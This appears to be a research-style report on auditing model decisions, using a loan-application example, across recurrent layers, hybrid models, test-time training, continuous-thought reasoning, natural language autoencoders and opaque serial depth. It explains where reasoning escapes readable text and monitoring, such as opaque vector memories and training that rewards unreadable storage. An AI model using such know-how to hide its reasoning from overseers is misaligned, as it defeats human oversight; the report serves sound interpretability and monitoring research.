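The simplest recurrent layer is linear attention. It computes a key k, a value v and a query q for each token, as ordinary attention does. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, give its update rule, where S is the state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Each token adds its value to the state in the direction of its key. A later query retrieves each value in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

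With this rule, a state can fill up with overlapping entries, because nothing ever leaves it. The delta rule reduces the overlap. It first looks up what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference from the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The writing strength β is between 0 and 1. In the following example β is 1, each value is a single number and each key has two numbers, so the state has two numbers as well:

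| Token | Key | Value | Linear attention adds | Delta rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| debts | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | (2.28, 3.04) |
| Final state | | | (5, 4) | (4.28, 3.04) |

With linear attention, the auditor subtracts (2, 0) and gets (3, 4), which is exactly the state the layer would have reached without the name. The same subtraction fails with the delta rule. When "debts" arrives, the state already returns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for its key, so the layer writes 3.8 instead of 5. Subtracting (2, 0) then leaves (2.28, 3.04) instead of (3, 4), because the entry for "debts" depended on the name.

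The auditor can still correct for this. The update for "debts" erased 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96) of the name's entry, leaving (1.28, −0.96). Subtracting that remainder gives (3, 4) again. In practice, the auditor would have to carry the name's entry through the update for every later token.

Mamba uses gates instead. In the simplest case that Gu and Dao give, the state h changes as follows:

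hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

The layer computes the gate g from the current token. The gate sets how much of the old state the token replaces, from almost none when g is near 0 to almost all when g is near 1. If the name has contributed 2 to the state and the next three gates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, its remaining contribution is 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.16. An auditor who knows the gates can subtract this amount.

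Gates can also hide the effect of a patch. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found that the gates in Mamba models respond unusually strongly to boundary tokens, such as line breaks. If part of the state resets at a line break, patching that part just before the break will have no effect afterwards, even if the name mattered earlier in the line.

The newer Gated DeltaNet adds a decay gate to the delta rule, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also sets the strengths of erasing and writing separately. With separate strengths, an auditor could block a token from erasing older content while still letting it write its own.

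These subtractions all hold the later tokens' keys, values and gates fixed, which is only realistic in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector for "debts" contains information about the name, so its key, value and gate would have been different without the name. The auditor has to rerun the model from the name onwards to find the true counterfactual. Transformers have the same limit, since deleting the name's cache entry doesn't remove what later tokens have already copied from it.

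### Which tools carry over

Recurrent models have a residual stream and layers, so an auditor can patch a vector at one position or ablate a layer, as in a transformer. The auditor can also patch the recurrent state by copying every layer's state just after the name from Anna's run into Aisha's. In a purely recurrent model, earlier text can affect later text only through these states and a small buffer of recent tokens. One patch therefore replaces everything the model has retained up to that point.

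State patching also avoids the alignment problem that tokenization causes, because the state has the same shape however many tokens the name takes up.

Cutting the link between two particular tokens is much harder in a recurrent model. In a transformer, the auditor can stop the last token from attending to "Aisha" and leave every other connection in place. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) found no equally precise edit for Mamba, because a convolution blends neighbouring tokens and a nonlinear function changes the result before it reaches the state. The paper instead replaced what a token feeds into the recurrent part with an average over 10,000 tokens. This hides the token from all later tokens, so it can't show whether the last token got the information directly or through another token.

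Their other tools worked well. They patched activations in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 400 facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. Patching had the largest effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers, as in transformers. They could also insert a false fact by slightly changing one weight matrix in any of a range of layers. Unlike the MLPs in a comparable transformer, no component of Mamba specialised in the subject's last token.

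Other early studies applied transformer methods to recurrent models. Jiang and Zhang cite 2024 work by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, who traced Mamba's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested several methods, including steering, and found that some worked.

Jiang and Zhang's results show why finding one important set of components isn't enough. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, they selected 254 heads (groups of channels that share a gate) whose gates responded specifically to the start of the text. Ablating these heads greatly increased the model's loss on the first few tokens. But ablating another set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set, had at least as large an effect.

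The effect also depended on the kind of edit. Changing the gate inputs used to identify the heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' outputs moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. An auditor who edited only the gates would have concluded that the heads had little effect on the loss.

### Content that only the state reveals

An auditor who examines only the residual stream can miss information in the model's recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated both into words by estimating which later tokens each made more likely. They asked Mamba-2 about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. To answer, the model has to work out an intermediate concept, Seattle, that the question never names.

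"Seattle" was the top-ranked word in one layer's state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned at the end. This pattern doesn't hold for every concept. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never in the top 100 for the state.

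Wang and Reid also edited these concepts, and the results depended on where they made the edit. In questions with a hidden intermediate step, they might replace Brazil with Mexico, so that the right answer about the country's language becomes Spanish. In Mamba-3, editing only the state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while applying the same kind of edit to the state and the residual stream together never produced it.

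The joint edit still had a strong effect on a simpler task, where the model only had to name the new concept. In 677 of 728 trials, the edit put that concept among the five most likely next tokens. But in the two-step questions, this type of edit often made models output the concept itself, such as "Mexico", instead of using it to find the answer. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that an edit changed a model's reasoning just because the inserted concept appears in its output.

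### Hybrid models

Purely recurrent models are weak at retrieving exact details from earlier text, so developers often combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0-H, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear among the open models with this design. Three of every four layers are recurrent in Qwen3.5, and 36 of 40 are in the Granite models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Kimi-K3 also uses a form of delta-rule layer.

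In a hybrid model, patching the recurrent state no longer replaces the whole memory, because the attention layers keep their own entries for "Aisha" in the key-value cache. The auditor must copy both the states and the cache to replace all of it. Names with different numbers of tokens then cause alignment problems again.

Zeng and colleagues studied how the two kinds of layer work together. They gave models a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, an attention layer looks up the answer, but the three recurrent layers just before it determine which key it looks for.

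Patching showed that these three layers affect which question the model answers, even though ablating them left its accuracy at 100%. The researchers took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the three layers' states from one prompt into the other just before the last token. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the prompt that supplied the states. Accuracy stayed at 100% under ablation because later attention layers recovered the answer, a form of self-repair. But ablation did reduce the first attention layer's weight on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06.

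Patching one layer at a time also missed the effect. Copying the outputs of all three layers at the final position redirected 99% of answers, but copying any one of them redirected none. In the 27-billion-parameter model, redirecting 98% of answers required copying five such groups together. An auditor of a hybrid should therefore patch groups of recurrent layers as well as single ones. Starting with the residual stream also helps, because it contains the sum of all layer outputs up to that point.

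These experiments used short artificial lists, so they don't show that the same layers would determine a loan decision. But the mechanism does seem common to different recurrent designs. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in two Granite models with layers from Qwen3.5, using fitted linear maps to connect them, and accuracy recovered from at most 1% to 92% and 94%.

### Why these layers add only moderate serial depth

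A model's capacity for long chains of hidden reasoning can be measured by its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation steps that doesn't pass through readable text. Mamba's recurrent state passes from token to token without becoming text, but it increases this depth only moderately because its updates don't have to run one after another.

Suppose one token's update multiplies the state by 0.9 and adds 1, and the next token's update multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds 2. Together they change a state h to 0.5(0.9h + 1) + 2 = 0.45h + 2.5, which is again one multiplication and one addition. A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. It needs about 8 rounds for 200 tokens and 20 for a million. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, so their updates don't combine in this way and 200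 tokens take 200 steps.

Each update is linear in the old state, which makes the parallel form possible and lets an auditor calculate what remains of a name. The delta rule is also linear in the old state, but combining its updates requires multiplying matrices, which adds more depth. Redwood Research considers Kimi-K3's higher depth somewhat concerning for monitoring, though probably less so than the same depth reached by stacking more layers.

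### Vector memories between sessions

The states discussed so far normally disappear when a conversation ends. Some AI systems also keep memories for later sessions, and Taylor notes that current systems store those memories as text. If the bank's assistant has saved the note "Aisha missed a payment in March", an auditor can read it, delete it and run the June application again.

A future system might save internal vectors instead and feed them back into the model in later sessions, an arrangement Redwood Research calls an opaque memory bank. Deleting a vector would still show whether that memory as a whole affected the decision. But one vector could hold the missed payment, the applicant's religion and the tone of the conversation, so deleting it wouldn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

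For a cleaner test, the auditor can go back to the March session, change only the sentence about the payment, and let the model write a new memory. Replacing the original memory with this one before the June session works like activation patching across sessions. If the assistant also spoke to Aisha in April and May, the auditor has to rerun those sessions too, because the March memory may have influenced what the model saved then. Each memory passed from one session to the next adds to the opaque serial depth, as Redwood Research counts it.

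### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, the model updates some of its own weights as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, do this by training the model to predict the text it has just been given:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the prediction loss

Here η is the learning rate, and the average covers the latest batch of about 1,000 tokens. Only the last quarter of the model's blocks change, and only in one MLP each. A second MLP in each of these blocks stays fixed to protect earlier knowledge. The attention layers look back at most 8,000 tokens, so the changing weights have to carry information from further back. With 3 billion parameters, the model continued to match the performance of full attention as texts grew longer, and it was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens.

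The delta rule applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Yang and colleagues show that each of its updates is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns and the new value. Because the delta rule trains a linear map, an auditor can calculate what remains of a name in the state. But the MLPs are nonlinear, and the name also changes the weights at which the model computes every later gradient, so an auditor can't remove its influence by simple subtraction.

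A 200-token loan application is too short to trigger an update, but in a 128,000-token customer file, a name on the first page can influence all 128 updates. To change that name, the auditor has to restore the weights from before it appeared and repeat every update with the new name. The model also trains on its own output once that output fills a batch, so editing a long chain of thought can change the weights as well as the context.

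As with expert routing, the auditor can measure the total effect of the name by changing it and repeating all the updates, or the direct effect by changing only the text and keeping the original run's sequence of weights. The second method may combine weights and text that would never occur together.

The material that an auditor needs depends on where the memory is:

| Memory | What to snapshot | How to run the counterfactual |
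|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | Every layer's state and recent-token buffer, plus the key-value cache in a hybrid | Restore the point just before the edit and process the rest again |
| Vector memory | The stored vectors before each session, the session's inputs and the model version | Rerun the session that wrote the memory, then every later session it could affect |
| Changing weights | The weights, the tokens waiting for the next update and the attention cache | Restore the point before the edit and repeat all later updates |

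All three also need the sampling noise and software settings that any replay requires. Saving the changing weights after every update could take a lot of storage. If those weights made up a tenth of a 3-billion-parameter model, one copy at two bytes per weight would take 600 megabytes, and 128 copies about 77 gigabytes. A provider could instead save the starting weights and recompute the updates, but rounding differences could build up unless the training steps are deterministic.

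Redwood Research is more concerned about Tandon and colleagues' method than about simpler forms of test-time training. The method's training procedure optimises the starting weights for performance after the updates, so it directly rewards the model for storing useful information in a form that people can't read.

Taylor also warns that future systems may keep updating their weights between sessions. If Anna applies on Monday and Aisha on Tuesday, different versions of the model may assess them. A fair comparison would have to run both applications on a frozen copy, and the result would apply only to that version.

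## What can an auditor still test when reasoning is not written in words?

When a model writes out its reasoning, an auditor can change one sentence and let the model continue from there. In latent reasoning, the model works partly or wholly in internal vectors that it never turns into text. The auditor can still overwrite such a vector, but a meaningful edit requires knowing what the vector represents and how to change only that.

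### Editing a written step

Suppose the bank's model writes five sentences about Aisha's application, and the third is "Her debt is too high for her income." The auditor can delete that sentence, keep the other four and ask the model for a decision. This may understate the sentence's importance, because the fourth and fifth may repeat the point or build on it. Changing the sentence to "Her debt is manageable" tests one specific claim, but the model might never have written that about this application.

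Resampling keeps the text in-distribution because the model writes every word. The auditor cuts the reasoning just before the third sentence and has the model write the rest 100 times. Suppose it approves Aisha in 50 of these runs, but in only 20 of 100 runs that continue from the original third sentence. The original sentence lowers her approval rate by 30 percentage points compared with what the model usually writes at that point. However, the edit is less well isolated, because the new sentences may differ from the original in more than the assessment of her debt.

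Written reasoning can strongly influence an answer. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning for one problem with the reasoning for another, and the answer changed in 95% of cases. Such a swap is a much cruder edit than changing one sentence.

A small edit can leave the decision unchanged for two reasons. The model may recover, for example by working out from the application that the debt is high and writing the point again two sentences later. The decision then depends on the debt even though deleting the sentence had no effect. Or the sentence may have no influence because the model's internal vectors already favour a rejection. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which written steps, including apparent self-checking, had little influence on the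 final answer. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can read the new text and compare the runs where the point returns with those where it doesn't.

### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

After picking a token, an ordinary model starts the next forward pass from that token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. A continuous-thought model skips the choice of token and feeds its last vector back in directly. Aswal and colleagues write the procedure like this:

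hₜ = F(E(x), e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

E(x) is the list of embeddings for the prompt, F is the transformer, and hₜ is its last-layer vector at the final position, called a thought. The function g turns the thought into the next input. After a fixed number of thoughts (six in the studies below), the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds each thought back into the model unchanged. Its training starts with written reasoning. In one training problem, 30% of 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the model has to find how many got neither. The written steps are 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60 and 600 − 240 = 360. Training replaces these steps with thoughts in stages until no written steps are left.

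CODI, a 2025 design, trains a student, which uses thoughts, alongside a teacher that reasons in words. The student has to give the right answer and match the teacher's internal vectors at chosen points. CODI's g is a small learned network.

A reasoning step stored as a vector can hold far more information than one written as a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, although a model can probably use only a small part of that reliably.

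The auditor can still use activation patching to copy all six thoughts from Anna's run into Aisha's. The positions line up even if the names have different numbers of tokens. If the decision changes from "reject" to "approve", the thoughts carried some of the name's influence. If it doesn't, the influence may have bypassed them, since the model can still attend to the name in the application. The auditor can no longer delete or reword a sentence, and can't resample a step because the model computes each thought deterministically from the previous ones.

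Other designs fall between words and free vectors. A blended design feeds back an average of token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. If the model assigns 60% probability to "high" and 40% to "manageable", the next input is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. A developer could also let a model learn its own discrete tokens. The auditor could list and swap these exactly, but would have to experiment to learn what each one does. A model can also write normal text while passing a vector forward alongside each token, in which case editing the text would leave the vectors unchanged.

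### What happens when researchers overwrite a thought

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of the six thoughts to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and counted how often the answer changed. They tested COCONUT and CODI versions of GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. On school maths problems, zeroing one thought changed roughly 10 to 20% of answers or more in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some thoughts, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others, and the stronger models changed their answers less often.

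Li and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing a thought may push the model off-distribution. On one model, they compared zeroing with five other edits, which used average thoughts, random noise or both. The same steps mattered most under the strong edits, while the weaker and noisier edits changed fewer answers. The ranking of steps is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the effects. This consistency doesn't show that the edits were in-distribution, since average vectors can be off-distribution too.

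They also measured how changing one step affected the answer the model would give at each later step. For models that reason in words, they again edited the internal vector at the end of each written step, not the text. In these models, at least 60% of the influence on the maths problems passed between neighbouring steps. In the latent models, much more of it skipped over neighbouring steps to later ones. An auditor who edits the second thought and then looks only at the third could miss most of the effect.

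Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at once. They worked with GPT-2 small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and trained a control that has the same number of thinking positions but fills them with fixed, learned pause tokens instead of fed-back vectors. These are the percentages of maths problems each version solved:

| Type of thought | GPT-2, with | GPT-2, without | Llama, with | Llama, without |
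|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 35.7 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| COCONUT, training stages mixed | 30.8 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Pause tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

A large drop in accuracy when an auditor removes COCONUT's thoughts doesn't prove that their content was important. Removing them also removes positions where the model can compute and gives it a format it didn't see at the end of training. COCONUT seems to need its thoughts, but the Llama model with pause tokens also seems to need its pauses, even though it never feeds a vector back as input.

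Patching separates these explanations better. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a different problem, then replaced its thoughts with those from the original problem. In GPT-2, restoring all six thoughts together brought the output of COCONUT and CODI closer to the original than restoring any other part did, while restoring single thoughts had little effect. In Llama, restoring CODI's thoughts still had a strong effect, but restoring COCONUT's did almost nothing, even though removing them had cut accuracy by 21 points. The patched vectors are real states of the model, so patching is closer to in-distribution than zeroing, but it pairs thoughts about one problem with a prompt about another.

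On a second task, which required following links between categories, the thoughts hardly affected accuracy. GPT-2 with COCONUT solved 98.0% of the problems with them and 97.8% without. The researchers then looked for the directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing those directions did not reduce accuracy on this task, but amplifying them changed answers more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that a model may be able to use thoughts it doesn't need. However, the amplification went up to 100 times the normal size, which is out of distribution, so the result doesn't show that these directions change answers in normal use.

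Chang and colleagues made gentler edits in a study of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. When they rotated an early thought slightly towards one from a similar solved problem, keeping its length the same, 21.5% of answers changed. A small step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1% of answers. An edited thought can keep its length and still be unlike those the model normally produces. For example, the vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but a model may only ever produce thoughts near the first. Small rotations towards a real thought are still more likely to resemble the model's normal thoughts than replacing a thought with zeros or amplifying it a hundredfold.

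The step towards the correct answer is also limited as an audit because it finds whatever change to the vector makes an answer more likely, whether or not that change corresponds to a reason. An auditor could use it to push Aisha's application towards approval without learning whether the edit had altered how the model represented her debt, her income or her name.

### Where the three studies disagree

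The studies differ most on whether a readable thought is evidence of reasoning. Chang and colleagues found that a simple linear map could predict the vectors of a written solution from the thoughts, and they call the thoughts faithful encodings of reasoning steps, but they had no control without fed-back vectors. When Aswal and colleagues translated thoughts into their most likely tokens, the correct intermediate results appeared more often in the GPT-2 control with pause tokens than in CODI. On the category task, the same control reproduced a pattern that earlier researchers had interpreted as a search through several paths at once. Readable patterns are therefore weak evidence of how a model reasons, unless an intervention also shows that they affect the answer.

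Researchers also disagree about which thoughts matter. Chang and colleagues describe the early ones as causal hubs. In their test, removing all six thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first reduced this to 8.7%. That 2-point difference is about a sixth of the total, as one would expect if all six mattered equally. Li and colleagues often found peaks in the middle, which doesn't support the hub claim either.

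In a study by Chang and colleagues, transplanting all of a model's unwritten thoughts from one problem to another changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. They nevertheless argue that thoughts transfer a plan better than text does, because 48.3% of thought transplants pointed towards the donor problem's answer, against 30% of text transplants. If this score counts how often the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would produce. A more natural reading is that these models depended little on their thoughts and heavily on written reasoning when they had it.

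Removing the thoughts changed far fewer answers here than in the smallest models. In GPT-2, COCONUT lost 28 points, so at least 28% of its answers changed. Larger models may bypass their thoughts more, which would fit the smaller effects that Li and colleagues saw in stronger models. But Chang and colleagues don't break these results down by model, so size is only one possible explanation.

### Vectors made of words

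Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is a much larger model, with 26 billion parameters, and its vectors are easier to read. It writes by diffusion. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, though usually it needs only 12 to 16. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blended vector:

s = Σ p(v) × e(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, with p(v) its probability and e(v) its embedding. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether these blends carry important hidden information. They kept the probabilities of the top 8 tokens at each position and made all the others equal, which erased any message in the less likely tokens. Performance on coding, maths and science tests didn't fall, either with this change or when they kept only tokens with a probability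 above 3%.

Even in the first step, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched the final text within ten positions or were close to it in meaning. The blends therefore consist mostly of guesses about the text. If one accepts them as readable, the model's opaque serial depth falls from 28.6 times to 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model.

Some reasoning still appears only between steps. The researchers asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of earlier ones, with any final digit 3 replaced by the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". An auditor with only the finished text could not edit the 3 because it no longer appears there.

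Later words can also change earlier ones. When the researchers asked for the number of squares between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, the model first favoured 9, then corrected it to 8 as it filled in the reasoning. An edit to one sentence can therefore affect the sentences before it, so the auditor has to compare the whole block.

An auditor can work with the words in a blend. In Aisha's case, the auditor could move probability from "high" to "manageable" at one position and let the remaining steps run. Engels and colleagues removed information from the blends but didn't try to insert a chosen meaning, so their study doesn't show how well this would work. The model might undo the edit in the next step, because it predicts every position again. Holding the edit in place through every step would prevent this, but could force the model into a combination it would never reach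 on its own.

What an auditor can test depends on the model's design. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token embeddings, whereas COCONUT can feed back any vector its last layer produces. Engels and colleagues warn that future models with other architectures, or with a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers, may be much harder to read.

### Translating a vector into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need vectors built from words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how researchers at Anthropic train two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an internal vector and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*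 explains, nobody knows what a vector really encodes, so the researchers treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure this as

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

Always guessing the mean vector would score 0 and perfect reconstruction 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped in real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

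Descriptions can also contain false details. For example, for a text about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

A good reconstruction score also doesn't prove that a method gives insight into the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that took in vectors from 12 positions. Much of a score can therefore come from repeating the input. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* similarly found that such methods can succeed on common benchmarks without access to the model's internals.

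Bazzani and Mossing offer evidence that descriptions of a model's vectors add something beyond the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. The model did better from descriptions of its own vectors than from the text itself with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The benefit may shrink in stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

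### Can an auditor write a meaning back in?

The reconstructor turns text into vectors, so an auditor can edit a description and convert it back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's vector referred to a planned rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then reconstructed a vector from each version. Instead of inserting the new vector, which would also have brought in its reconstruction errors, they added the difference between the two to the original:

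new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here h is the original vector, Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the unedited one, and α sets the strength of the edit. With a large enough α, the edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

An auditor can therefore sometimes move a vector towards a chosen meaning, but cannot set it precisely. The edit is addressable in words but poorly isolated, because the researchers changed a whole family of related words and the reconstructor may change other things along with them. Whether the edit stays in-distribution depends on its strength, α, and the strength needed to change an answer may exceed anything the model normally produces. If the reconstruction misses 20 to 40% of the variance, the missing part could include the detail the auditor wants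 to change.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the description was right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. Adding or removing the relevant direction can show that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but that state might represent only that the prompt looks artificial, and it would respond to the same edits. In the loan case, changing "high debts" to "manageable debts" in a description might flip the decision by making the applicant seem better in general. The auditor can check for this by making the same edit in the application itself, and by adding unrelated directions of equal size to see how often they also flip the decision.

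Bazzani and Mossing directly tested whether descriptions reveal what caused an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A second model tried to determine the same thing from the NLA's description of the vector at the mark. Its success rate rose early in the NLA's training, but neither longer training nor a better NLA design raised it further.

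One possible reason is that a vector contains little information about what the model would have done with a different input. Bazzani and Mossing cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods of reading internal vectors, including NLAs, gave no better predictions than the transcript alone. An auditor can use a description to decide which edit to try, but has to run the edited case to find out whether the edit changes the decision.

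## How much can a model work out without writing, and how does looping change that?

A model that reasons in words still does part of its work between tokens. Before the bank's model writes "Her debt is too high for her income", it has to find both figures in the application and compare them. These steps happen inside a forward pass, so they aren't in the written reasoning that an auditor can edit. The architecture largely determines how many steps fit between two tokens.

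### Counting the steps between words

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. "Serial" means that each step depends on the one before it. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but adding them in simultaneous pairs takes only three rounds. The measure counts rounds because a transformer can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

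The definition comes from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, that take at most two inputs each. The depth of a computation f is the longest path through the shallowest circuit that performs it:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

opaque serial depth = max over readable values u of Depth(computing u from earlier readable values)

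The circuits must also be of reasonable size. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table would make any computation look shallow.

A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). The output takes 3 steps to multiply and add.

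Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is practically impossible, but the depth of any working circuit gives an upper limit on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits of 4,490 with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so the limit grew much more slowly than model size. Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower. Software that calculates the limit automatically gave 4,096 for one with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers because its experts are arranged side by side.

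Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some problems, including certain planning problems, unless they are impossibly large. A model with low opaque depth has to write down intermediate results to solve them, and an auditor can edit those results.

### Which text counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which values count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed a fixed rule, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) also sets out. Under this rule, a model's output breaks the opaque chain only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as prose, code or images. Almost every token must have got its meaning from that training. The rule also excludes output if developers changed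 the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, or sent gradients backwards through the tokens in training, which would tune them like internal vectors.

An ordinary chain of thought passes this test, but continuous thoughts, blends of several token embeddings, and tokens that a model invents all fail it. Redwood Research therefore counts DiffusionGemma's blended vectors as opaque and rates the model as deep, even though Engels and colleagues found that the blends consist mostly of guesses about the text.

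The rule also closes a loophole. A developer could translate a model's vectors into long passages of text between steps, translate the text back into vectors, and describe the result as reasoning in words. If training optimised the text to reconstruct the vectors, it doesn't count as reasoning in words, because it could have become an arbitrary code.

Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment can apply the rule before training starts. The drawback is that ordinary later training never changes the result. For example, if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's measured depth stays the same.

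### From one pass to a thousand

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the number of entries in each token's vector, and context length is the number of tokens the model can take in. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running the same layers repeatedly without readable text in between multiplies this number:

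| Design | Passes without readable text | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer that reasons in words | 1 | 5,160 |
| The same layers run twice per token | 2 | 10,320 |
| Continuous thoughts, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 5,160,000 |

For the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives a depth of 1,976 and Redwood's detailed count gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model because each of their gates does less computation. Depths are therefore comparable only when they are counted by the same rules. For developers who keep their architecture secret, Redwood recommends reporting its depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

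Depth has grown slowly in models that reason in words. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers spend it in the usual proportions, depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Adding a second loop doubles depth immediately. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, so a model that used a thousand continuous thoughts would be far deeper than any of them.

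### What the number misses

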